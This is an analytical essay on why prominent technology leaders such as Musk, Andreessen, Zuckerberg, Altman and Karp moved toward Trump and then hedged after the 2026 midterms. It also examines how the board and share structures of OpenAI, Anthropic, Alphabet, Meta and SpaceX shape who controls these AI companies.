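Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his investment firm. In late September 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still called him a Trump adviser.

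### Protest and partnership in 2026

In January 2026 a federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Hundreds of technology workers then signed an open letter asking their chief executives to call the White House, cancel contracts with the immigration agency and speak out. The campaign resembled the one in 2017, but this time few famous leaders joined it.

Eight months later, on September 29, the heads of several technology companies had lunch with Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page agreement on AI safety, which Trump called morally binding. According to Basu, the agreement made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

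Accounts of the guest list for the White House luncheon differ. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, names Zuckerberg, Pichai, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds Musk. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026) also places Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the White House. This is probably a mistake, because Altman gave a keynote at an OpenAI event the same day.

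Taking part was weak evidence of a leader's politics. Amodei also signed the agreement, though Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

Kim (2026) reports in *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* that Trump gave medals to Musk, Huang and Brin on October 8. Brin, who shared a stage with Trump, had protested against him at an airport less than ten years earlier.

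### The companies' response to the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and some of them had campaigned against AI. They promised to question technology executives under oath from January and to investigate Musk's dealings with the government.

Before the vote, Palantir and Meta had already hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI had hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Democrats' Senate leader, according to a Financial Times report by Miller and Morris (2026), published in Arabic as *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*. Late in the campaign, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he would not give the main pro-AI super PAC the further $25 million he had promised. He and his wife had already given it $25 million, and employees had objected.

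After the election, the prediction market company Kalshi cut ties with its adviser Donald Trump Jr. and blamed his investment firm's stake in a competitor. Passantino (2026) notes in *Big Tech's Left Turn* that Trump Jr.'s firm had already made that investment in August.

The executives who spoke anonymously to Miller and Morris were fairly open about hedging their political bets. One at Meta said the company always does this. Another, at a large public company, planned to support both sides in the next election because he expected voters to turn against the Democrats within two years.

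Neither party has been very welcoming to technology leaders. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, wants the party to hold AI billionaires to account instead of taking their donations. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, said his party should send the technology people back to Silicon Valley.

### How to label the individual leaders

Long-standing conservatives are leaders who held broadly right-wing views well before 2024. I would call a move a conversion if it came before the leader had much to gain, involved some sacrifice and lasted after the benefits had gone. A move that followed election results looks more like accommodation.

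| Leader | Best label for the move towards Trump | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Long-standing conservative | High |
| Elon Musk | Conversion | Fairly high |
| Marc Andreessen | Long-standing conservative who came back to the party | Moderate |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Accommodation | Fairly high |
| Sam Altman | Accommodation | Moderate |
| Alex Karp | Accommodation | Low |
| Reid Hoffman | No move; stayed with the Democrats | High |

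These labels describe the leaders' support for a party or a president. A leader can convert on immigration and accommodate on tariffs, so one label won't fit all of a person's views.

### Elon Musk

Musk says he voted for Democrats for most of his life, including Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Biden in 2020. In May 2022 he said that Democrats had become the party of "division & hate" and that he would now vote Republican. A month later he said he had voted for a Republican for the first time, in a Texas congressional election.

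The best evidence that Musk sincerely changed his views is the timing. He left the Democrats in 2022, when they controlled the White House and Congress, and a businessman who wanted only to please the government would not have done so then. He bought Twitter that October and had been promoting right-wing views on immigration and gender there for well over a year before he endorsed Trump.

Musk's alliance with Trump was less stable than his views. He left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking Trump's main tax and spending bill because it would add to the national debt. On June 5 he claimed Trump would have lost the 2024 election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. In July Musk said he was starting a new political party.

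The party came to nothing. By November 2025 Musk was back at a White House dinner, and in 2026 he became the biggest known donor of the midterms, giving almost entirely in support of Republicans. On election day he posted "Vote red today!" and deleted it hours later, once it was clear that Republicans were losing badly. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk deleted ‘Vote Red today’ post after Republicans’ 2026 midterm losses* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found archived copies of the post.

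Two weeks later Musk told a New York Times conference that he was "not MAGA". Barrow (2026), in *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election*, quotes him as saying that both parties had good and bad points, and that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money he had spent. His change was smaller than these remarks suggest. He regretted spending so much "and not seeing much for it", but he wondered if the result would have been worse without him, and he didn't say that he had supported the wrong candidates.

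Musk also called himself "ideologically quite moderate", which his interviewer questioned, according to *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026). He said his aim had been to stop Democrats from holding a supermajority in the House and Senate along with the White House. But the presidency was not on the ballot, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Musk may have been thinking ahead to 2028, but his stated aim is a weak explanation of what he did in 2026.

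Musk had an obvious reason to sound moderate. NPR's *Elon Musk will face scrutiny from Democrats after midterms* (2026) predicts investigations of his time at DOGE and his companies' government contracts. I would therefore call his shift from 2022 to 2024 a conversion but not count November 2026 as a second one, at least until he does something that demands more of him than an interview.

### Marc Andreessen

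Andreessen had supported Democrats before he backed Mitt Romney in 2012. In 2016, while backing Clinton, he said the idea of choking off immigration made him sick to his stomach. In 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump, who was promising mass deportations.

On the July 2024 podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz said they were endorsing Trump because he would be better for start-ups, and they talked mostly about taxes, cryptocurrency and AI. Andreessen said he spent about half his time in the weeks after the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, helping with policy and interviewing candidates for government jobs.

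I am only moderately confident that Andreessen is a returning conservative. He supported Democrats both before and after backing Romney, which would also fit someone who picks whichever candidate looks better for his industry at the time.

Andreessen's firm kept spending on politics through the 2026 midterms. He is not on Passantino's list of technology leaders who made gestures to the left in the days after the vote. His silence could mean that his views are settled, or just that he had less to fear from congressional investigators than a large government contractor did.

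### Mark Zuckerberg

In 2013 Zuckerberg co-founded FWD.us, a group that campaigns for more open immigration, and in 2016 he criticised people who wanted to build walls. He never endorsed a presidential candidate, but Republicans disliked him, partly because he and his wife gave about $400 million to help run the 2020 election and because Facebook suspended Trump's account in January 2021.

Mark Zuckerberg became friendlier toward Trump in the summer of 2024. He called Trump's raised fist after the attempt on his life "badass", though he again declined to endorse anyone. In August he wrote to a Republican committee chairman that the Biden administration had pressed his company to remove posts about Covid-19 and that he regretted not objecting more. Around the same time, Trump published a book in which he threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in the election.

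The larger changes came after Trump won. Zuckerberg had dinner at Mar-a-Lago in November 2024. In January 2025 Meta made Joel Kaplan, a longtime Republican, its head of global affairs, ended its American fact-checking programme and agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension.

Much of this then reversed. Zuckerberg stood beside Trump at the White House in September 2026 and spoke in favour of the safety agreement. Passantino reports that Meta announced Kaplan's departure in late October, when Democrats looked likely to win. According to Miller and Morris, a Democrat named Brian Rice now has a bigger role, while Kaplan's Republican deputy is staying "for now".

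I call this accommodation mainly because Kaplan's promotion and departure each came as his party was gaining or losing power. But accommodation doesn't explain everything. Zuckerberg defended free expression in a long 2019 speech, so he may have welcomed the end of fact-checking whoever was president. Kaplan may also have wanted to leave.

### Sam Altman

Altman wrote in 2016 that it was "chilling to watch Trump in action" for anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s. He later donated to Biden's re-election campaign.

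After the 2024 election, Sam Altman donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump took office, Altman stood next to him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The day after Trump promoted Altman's company's project, Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully had changed his perspective and that he should have done more of his own thinking.

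Altman never became a Republican. In July 2025 he called himself politically homeless and said people should be free to make a lot of money, which society should then find ways to share widely. Most founders in the 2017 survey chose a similar combination, so his opinions on economic policy may have changed much less than his opinion of Trump.

In a message to OpenAI staff during the protests of January 2026, Sam Altman said that immigration enforcement was going too far, but he also called Trump a very strong leader.

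On the night of the 2026 midterms, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this principle should constrain AI progress. Passantino reads the post as a cryptic gesture to Democrats. It may have been, but the post doesn't mention a party, and OpenAI had also been dealing with serious safety failures for weeks. I give the post very little weight as evidence either way.

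### Alex Karp

Karp, Palantir's chief executive, is the hardest to classify. In 2015 he told employees that he respected nothing about Trump, according to a video that leaked two years later. For years he called himself a socialist or a progressive, while Palantir sold software to the armed forces and immigration authorities under presidents of both parties. He also gave money to Biden's re-election campaign.

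Karp then moved towards Trump. Zhang (2026), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, reports that he gave $1 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. in 2024. Barrow lists him among the donors to Trump's White House ballroom. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*, notes that he also defended Trump against the charge of fascism and boasted that Palantir was completely anti-woke. In the spring of 2026, Karp told CNBC that AI would reduce the power of highly educated, often female voters who mostly support Democrats.

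About a week after the midterms, Karp used the word "progressive" eight times in one interview with Politico. He said he had been a Democrat his whole life and that all of Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". Mullick (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Karp open to backing democrats in 2028* that Karp could support a Democrat for president in 2028.

Part of this may be literally true, because a person can give money to a Republican and remain a registered Democrat. But Karp's account leaves out two years of support for Trump. Some critics also reject what he says about the earlier years. Six months before the election, Dardari (2026) argued in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* that Karp had never been on the left. The piece was published by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence.

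Accommodation fits the timing of both moves. I have low confidence in that label because it is accurate only if Karp's underlying views stayed roughly the same, and the record doesn't establish what they were. He has supported a strong military much more consistently than he has supported either party.

### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman is a useful comparison because he had much in common with the people who switched. He worked at PayPal with Thiel, Musk and Sacks, became a billionaire and invested in AI companies. He also shared some of their complaints about Democrats. In July 2024 he publicly said he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, the Biden official in charge of enforcing competition law against big technology companies.

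Hoffman supported Harris anyway, as he had supported Clinton and Biden. He didn't court Trump after Trump returned to office, and in January 2026 he urged other Silicon Valley leaders to speak out against the administration instead of hoping the trouble would pass. His record suggests a rich investor could object to the Democrats' regulators and still prefer the party. His position was easier than Zuckerberg's or Karp's, since by then he wasn't running a large company that depended on federal decisions.

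### What a reversal within days of an election reveals

An election changes who can award contracts, write laws and issue subpoenas, so it gives sincere and insincere people the same reason to say friendly things about the winners. Such statements are therefore poor evidence of what the speakers believe.

Suppose that half of the leaders who praised Trump secretly disagreed with him and half meant it. After the Democrats win, 90% of the secret critics and 80% of the true supporters distance themselves from Trump, because both groups want to avoid an investigation. The chance that a leader who distances himself was a secret critic is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. It was 50% before he spoke, so we have learned almost nothing about whether his praise was sincere.

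Suppose some leaders had criticised Trump before the election, when doing so might have lost them a contract. If there were as many secret critics as true supporters, and 30% of the critics but only 2% of the supporters spoke out, the chance that a leader who did so was a secret critic would be 0.30 ÷ 0.32, or 94%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much more we can learn from a statement that puts the speaker's business at risk.

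The move towards Trump calls for similar caution. Altman's praise of him in January 2025 deserves about as much scepticism as Karp's progressivism in November 2026. Musk's attack on Trump in June 2025 is better evidence of his views, because Trump was in power and could hurt Musk's companies.

We also can't tell from a quick reversal which of the two positions was insincere. Karp would give much the same interview whether he had been a Democrat all along and supported Trump to protect Palantir's business, or had come to agree with Trump and was now courting Democrats for the same reason.

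A leader who changed sides at a suspicious time may still be sincere. People sometimes keep quiet under one government and say what they think under the next, and a heavy defeat can give a donor real doubts about a party.

The reversals show that these leaders' public loyalties can change quickly when power changes hands. Whom they praised under the last government is therefore a weak guide to how their companies will behave under the next one. Their beliefs may become clearer before the 2028 election if Republicans start to look like winners again, because supporting Democrats would then be risky.

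## Competing explanations for the shift

Musk and a few venture capitalists backed Trump before the 2024 election, the heads of most large companies waited until he had won, and most employees' politics didn't change. Any explanation has to account for these differences and for how few people shifted. The New York Review of Books found only about a dozen high-ranking Silicon Valley figures besides Musk who declared support for Trump during the campaign.

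The six usual explanations can all be partly true, since one leader can have several reasons for shifting. But they lead to different predictions about which leaders should have moved right and when.

| Explanation | Who should move most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-era policy | Investors in cryptocurrency and start-ups; companies facing antitrust cases | After 2021, as the policies appeared |
| Falling valuations | Leaders whose companies or funds lost the most | From 2022, easing as values recovered |
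| Conflict with employees | Heads of large companies with many activist staff | From about 2013 |
| Hostile criticism | Leaders who attracted the most criticism, especially in social media | From about 2016 |
| Ideological conviction | People who had held similar beliefs for years | At any time, even when it cost them something |
| Contracts and protection | Companies that depend most on federal decisions | Whenever power changes hands or seems about to |

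### The Biden administration's policies

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published eleven days before they endorsed Trump, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) accused the federal government of growing hostility to start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They complained that regulators were threatening blockchain companies, which build the technology behind cryptocurrency, and were starting to treat AI companies the same way. They also said that regulators were pressing banks to drop start-ups the regulators disliked and stopping big companies from buying start-ups, and that defence and intelligence agencies preferred established suppliers. They argued that the proposed tax on unrealised gains would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the funds that invest in them.

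They promised to judge politicians on these issues alone, regardless of party. If we take them at their word, they chose Trump for his technology policy and had not become conservatives.

The economist Noah Smith explained the complaint about acquisitions in *Understanding the new Tech Right*, published in Noahpinion the same month. Antitrust enforcement is supposed to help small companies compete with big ones, but most successful start-ups never become giants, and their investors often get their money back by selling the company to one. If regulators block such sales, the investors lose their most likely way to cash out. The few start-ups that do become giants can expect the government to sue them.

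Cryptocurrency gave some investors an even more direct interest in the election. Smith pointed out that Bitcoin pays its owners no income, so its price depends on how many people want to hold it, and the government can encourage or discourage them. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the industry's leading investor, had given nearly $50 million to political committees in about seven months. Most of it went to Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency committee, so the firm's spending closely matched its stated complaints.

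The tax proposal's influence is harder to assess. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) argued that Andreessen and Horowitz worried less about their own tax bills than about how venture capital could keep working under such a tax. But it also argued that this problem made the tax unlikely to take effect, so the proposal may have mattered more as a sign of where Democrats were heading.

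Critics of this explanation reply that Biden wasn't especially hostile to technology. Semafor noted that his administration had put a lot of public money into the industry and consulted it on AI rules. Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, argued that Biden's officials were trying to oversee technology like any other industry, and that this outraged leaders who thought of themselves as special. Smith considered the AI rules burdensome and doubted they were useful. Krugman and Smith largely agree about what the government did but disagree about whether the industry had good reason to object.

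A bigger difficulty for the policy explanation is that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple all faced federal antitrust cases, yet their chief executives didn't endorse Trump. Smith suspected that some people at these companies supported him but kept quiet for fear of attracting more attention from regulators. There is little evidence either way. A simpler possibility is that Trump offered them less. The first recent federal cases against Google and Facebook date from late 2020, when he was still president. He had often attacked the big companies, and his running mate, J.D. Vance, had praised the work of Biden's antitrust chief, Lina Khan. Cryptocurrency investors, by contrast, could expect a clear improvement. The policy explanation works better if leaders were comparing what each candidate would do for them than if they were simply reacting to Biden.

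### The fall in valuations

Technology companies lost a lot of their market value in 2022. Smith argued that taxes and regulation had seemed unimportant while the industry was making easy money, but began to matter when money was harder to make. He compared this to the late 1970s, when American corporations under pressure turned to the Republicans for lower taxes and fewer rules. He thought technology was maturing and starting to behave like other mature industries.

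The fall in valuations roughly coincided with the shift. Smith recalled a founder telling him in a San Francisco bar in 2022 that the industry was moving towards Trump, and Musk left the Democrats that year. But the fall affected nearly everyone in the industry, so it can't explain why Andreessen endorsed Trump while Vinod Khosla, another well-known investor, organised against him. AI was booming by 2023, so AI companies should have had the least reason to move, yet Sam Altman of OpenAI praised Trump once Trump was president. The fall in valuations probably made other grievances feel more urgent but created few new ones.

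### Conflict with employees

In a January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, Andreessen described an unspoken agreement that he calls "the Deal". Under it, from the 1990s, an entrepreneur could build a company, get rich, give the money away and be admired for all three, while a friendly government helped. He thinks this began to break down in 2013, when young employees, radicalised by the Iraq War and the financial crisis, started pressing companies to police hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen was on Facebook's board and says he was present at some of the first discussions.

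His history is selective. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* points out that many executives and investors never accepted the Deal, because they gave to both parties or were committed libertarians.

The left-wing writer John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, agrees with Andreessen that the conflict was between owners and professional staff. He describes the tech right as owners taking back control from educated employees, who had become more interested in unions and socialism. His model is Musk's purchase of Twitter, after which Musk dismissed much of the staff and took charge of what appeared on the site.

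This explanation best accounts for the employees remaining Democrats, because it treats them as the other side in the dispute. Those who became owners may have shifted somewhat. People in those circles told Semafor that a surprising number of mid-level executives who had got rich from company shares were drifting away from the Democrats. That evidence is second-hand, though, and donation records show at most a small change among employees overall.

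Employee activism explains less well why some leaders shifted before others. Google and Meta had large, politically active workforces, but their leaders waited until after the election, while the investors who endorsed Trump in July ran firms with far fewer staff. The explanation must also account for a long delay. Andreessen says the activism began in 2013, yet he supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and says he began to have serious doubts only in 2018 or 2019.

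Microsoft, Google, Meta and Zoom had already cut diversity programmes by mid-2024, as Noah Smith noted on his blog Noahpinion, so leaders didn't need a Republican president to win these disputes either. Smith thought companies with large monopoly profits could afford to indulge their employees' causes, but that this became harder when profits came under pressure. A commenter on the article added that a weaker job market left bosses freer to show right-wing views they already held, in which case part of the shift was in what leaders dared to say.

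### Hostile press coverage and Democratic criticism

Until the mid-2010s, liberals were generally friendly to the technology industry. After 2016, many of them blamed Facebook for Trump's victory, and press coverage became much more negative. Smith argues that people who are constantly attacked begin to side with their attackers' opponents, a process called negative polarisation. He doesn't think the leaders were merely thin-skinned, because bad coverage is often an early sign of hostile policy.

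Krugman objects that criticism of the technology industry came from more than journalists and Democrats. He cites Brookings research that found confidence in large technology companies fell among Americans of every age, race, sex, education level and party. Andreessen had blamed universities for teaching students to hate America. Krugman calls this explanation "completely crazy" because people who never attended an elite university had lost confidence too. His later article, *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, uses Gallup polls to date the peak of the industry's popularity to about 2015 or 2016.

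Krugman's evidence is also a problem for Smith's argument. Republicans had turned against technology companies too, accusing them of censoring conservatives, and Smith himself says the industry's image suffered more among Republicans than among Democrats. If attacks from one party simply drove technology leaders towards the other, Republican attacks should have kept them with the Democrats.

The best explanation is probably that criticism hurts more when it comes from people one knows. Leaders in the San Francisco area mostly had liberal colleagues, friends and newspapers. According to Semafor, resentment at being misunderstood mattered more to men like Musk and Andreessen than calculations about policy. Krugman thinks the leaders' outrage was sincere but also served as a warning to politicians who were considering new rules, so their complaints about the press are poor evidence of which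 motive came first.

### Ideological conviction

Some leaders may simply believe that the left is wrong about technology. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) states this view most clearly. It argues that population and natural resources can't grow forever, so technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and that growth pays for everything else people want. It cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest. On this view, rules that slow technology hurt the public far more than they hurt the rich.

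He takes this argument furthest with AI. He says AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war, so more people will die if it is slowed down, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes sustainability, technology ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, under which new technologies should be shown to be safe before people use them widely. Someone who believes this would regard Democratic AI policy as morally wrong as well as expensive.

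The beliefs in Andreessen's manifesto explain his opposition to strict AI rules better than they explain his support for Trump. He wrote that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that its supporters could be on the left or the right. He rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people. Most founders in the 2017 survey could have agreed with that.

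Andreessen also says that meetings with Biden's officials alarmed him. Mind Matters, a website that covers AI, quotes a January 2025 New York Times interview in which he recalled an official saying that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same for the mathematics behind AI. He gave this account after he had changed sides. If it is accurate, his convictions and his fear of particular policies would have pushed him in the same direction.

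Convictions can also come from business interests. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that the industry's thinkers had become "drunk on its own business model". An investor whose returns come from a few enormous successes has a financial reason to see rapid growth as the highest good, and may fully believe that it is.

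*How liberals lost tech* (McGillis, 2026) makes the strongest case that ideology came first. McGillis argues that populism is "the whole point" for Peter Thiel and those around him, whereas most liberal accounts describe the tech right as joining Trump for deregulation and tolerating the populism. Thiel regards the Democrats, elite institutions and much of the technology industry as defenders of a stagnant order. In January 2020, a year before Biden took office, he wrote about a "broken generational compact" that had left younger Americans worse off.

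This explanation fits Thiel well, since he has supported Trump since 2016. It explains much less about the people who joined in 2024, and McGillis accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have moved because of policy. In The Argument's *The Tech Right's Origin Story*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun stresses the industry's feeling that Biden had betrayed it. She also reported that some of the people who joined in 2024 were embarrassed and retreating after Trump's first year back in office. That was months before the midterms, when Republicans still controlled Washington, so this retreat is more likely than the gestures of November 2026 to reflect real disappointment. But the report is based on one observer's impressions.

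### Contracts and protection

Smith also offered a more cynical explanation, that business leaders had a reason to side with the likely winner whatever they believed. This predicts the behaviour of large companies better than any other explanation. These companies had federal contracts, antitrust cases or both, and most of their leaders reconciled with Trump only after he had won. Unlike the other explanations, it also predicts that some would turn back towards the Democrats after the 2026 midterms.

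A desire to win favor with the party in power can't explain Thiel's support for Trump in 2016 or Musk's break with the Democrats in 2022, since the Democrats held the White House both times.

For investors, this motive is hard to separate from a preference for certain policies. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the firm's founders as saying that the future of their business was "literally at stake". Looser cryptocurrency rules help every company in that industry, including those whose owners voted for Harris, while a contract or a dropped investigation helps one company. Industry-wide benefits give a leader a reason to want Trump to win, but the prospect of help for a single company gives its leader a reason to be seen supporting him, even after the election.

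### Leaving the party or arguing from within

These explanations address why leaders became unhappy with the Democrats, but unhappy supporters don't have to leave. Malhotra used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, where dissatisfied members of an organisation complain and try to change it, and exit, where they leave.

Under Obama, the industry used "voice", supporting the Democrats on most issues while pushing them from inside towards lighter regulation. Malhotra compared the industry with the CIO, a federation of labour unions that helped turn a party with segregationist leaders into a supporter of civil rights. The CIO had influence because it already agreed with the Democrats on labour issues. By late 2023, Malhotra no longer expected technology leaders to change the party from inside as the CIO had. They would have to work from outside the parties, and their ideas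 might become less influential.

The second forecast was wrong, at least at first, because Musk and David Sacks were working in the White House fourteen months later. The first was more accurate. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic members of Congress, in their primaries. Such spending doesn't fit neatly into Hirschman's two categories, because donors can use it to change which Democrats get elected without belonging to the party or joining its opponents.

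Hirschman's distinction also helps explain why leaders with similar complaints behaved differently. Reid Hoffman shared the complaint about Khan but stayed and voiced it. Exit is probably easier for an investor, whose partners may share his views, than for the head of a company with tens of thousands of mostly Democratic staff. That would help explain why investors moved first.

### Did the leaders keep their old views while the parties changed?

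The simplest explanation is that prominent leaders never liked regulation and the Democrats came to favour more of it. The 2017 survey supports the first claim, but it also found that most founders favoured free trade and more immigration. If the prominent leaders shared those views and hadn't changed them, they should have welcomed Trump's deregulation and regretted his tariffs and immigration limits.

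Technology leaders could have kept quiet about tariffs and visa restrictions without changing their views. Noahpinion estimated that tariffs would do fairly little damage to companies that write software or design hardware. It also considered visa restrictions like those of Trump's first term a limited danger, though a harsher crackdown could be much worse. A leader who agreed might accept both policies in exchange for lower taxes and lighter regulation. But a leader whose views had not changed would not have argued for the restrictions.

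Andreessen is the best test case because so many of his statements about immigration can be dated. He defended it in 2016. In his 2023 manifesto, he described technology as the work of "a virtual United Nations of talent", and in July 2024 he and Horowitz called for more high-skilled immigration.

His tone changed after the election. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said he regretted that his firm had at first refused to invest in Anduril, a defence company whose founder wanted to watch the Mexican border with sensor towers and drones. This isn't necessarily a reversal, since someone can want both more legal immigration and a better-guarded border, and the 2017 survey question was about the level of immigration.

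The messages Marc Andreessen sent in May 2025 to a private group that included Trump officials are harder to reconcile with his earlier views. *Leaked message show Marc Andreessen blasting elite colleges over DEI* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he called the combination of diversity programmes and immigration "politically lethal" and described both as forms of discrimination that had shut most Trump voters' children out of universities and corporate jobs. Less than a year earlier, he had wanted foreign graduates of American universities to stay and start companies.

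Andreessen's position on tariffs is less clear. In a 2025 conversation with the investor Joe Lonsdale, he discussed William McKinley, the president whose protectionism inspired Trump's. According to Lonsdale's summary, Andreessen explained that McKinley later moved to reciprocal tariffs, which a country lowers if its trading partners do the same, because American manufacturers needed foreign customers. Andreessen may have been accepting Trump's policy or politely trying to steer him towards freer trade.

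Ganz argues that the tech right accepts immigration limits because it wants a future with less need for workers, so a shortage of them doesn't worry it. This fits Andreessen's messages but not the 2024 agenda, which included admitting more skilled immigrants. Farrell's account, which Ganz quotes at length, fits the sequence of events better. Farrell argues that when an established political order breaks down, people become unsure what their interests are, and new ideas and allies help them decide. Andreessen made his harsher statements about immigration after he had joined Trump's side, as one would expect if he was picking up his allies' views. But he might have held those views for years and felt free to express them only then. Under either explanation, his public positions changed, not only those of the parties.

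## How leaders' politics reaches the policies of AI companies

A chief executive can change political sides without changing the company's policies, because directors may object, staff may threaten to leave, or a new policy may cost too much. A leader's politics affects policy most at companies where nobody can fire the leader.

### Who can remove the people in charge

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. But at the five frontier AI companies in the table, ordinary outside shareholders can't decide who controls the board.

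| Company | Who decides who sits on the board | Position of the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors | Sam Altman has no voting majority |
| Anthropic, after its planned share sale | A trust elects most directors; seven co-founders together control the other seats | Dario Amodei is one of the seven |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Sundar Pichai needs their support |
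| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Other shareholders can't outvote him |
| SpaceX, which bought Musk's company xAI in 2026 | Elon Musk | Only Musk can remove Musk |

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all use dual-class shares, so a minority owner can stay in control even as the company sells more stock. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 130 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 870, with one vote each. The founder has 13% of the shares but 1,300 of the 2,170 votes, or 60%. If the company then sells 400 new one-vote shares, the founder's stake falls to 9.3% of the shares but still carries 50.6% of the votes.

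Zuckerberg's position is almost identical to this example. He owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

Page and Brin have together held just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes for years. Pichai, who attended Trump's inauguration, runs the company only as long as they want him to. Brin's politics could therefore matter more to Google than Pichai's, though Brin would need Page's agreement to replace anyone.

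Musk has the most secure position. When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, he held 85.1% of the votes, through 93.6% of its ten-vote shares and 12.3% of its one-vote shares, investingLive (2026) reported. Those percentages imply that he owned about half of all shares in the two classes. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who help run large public pension funds, objected that the public would take on most of the financial risk without a matching say in who runs the company.

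According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), nobody else can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman of SpaceX while he holds most of the shares that carry ten votes each. In early 2024, by contrast, he told Tesla's shareholders that he wanted about 25% of the votes there, enough to be influential but "not so much that I can’t be overturned".

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

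OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the foundation and the company as having the same mission.

Only the foundation can appoint the group's directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. The foundation can also stop the release of a model on safety grounds. But the coalition notes that the foundation isn't the only body that can remove directors, and the foundation's own directors sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise.

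Altman is formally easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk, but a board's power to fire a chief executive is of little use if the staff would leave too. OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board.

OpenAI's restructuring depended on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One expert told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them to change those agreements if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

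Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it splits control between two groups. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

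The second group is the seven co-founders. They would jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This goes further than ordinary dual-class shares, because selling more stock would never dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives the details:

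- If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.
- The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' holding company for 90 days.
- Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares without ordinary votes.

The trust has one empty seat and four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank who once advised the Republican senator John McCain, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the members influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. They don't set strategy or approve what Claude, Anthropic's AI model, may say.

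Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust would stop the founders, because they can overrule it with the employees' support and the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. If he is right, a political change by Amodei alone would not redirect the company, but one shared by most of the founders and staff probably would.

### Checks on a leader who has the votes

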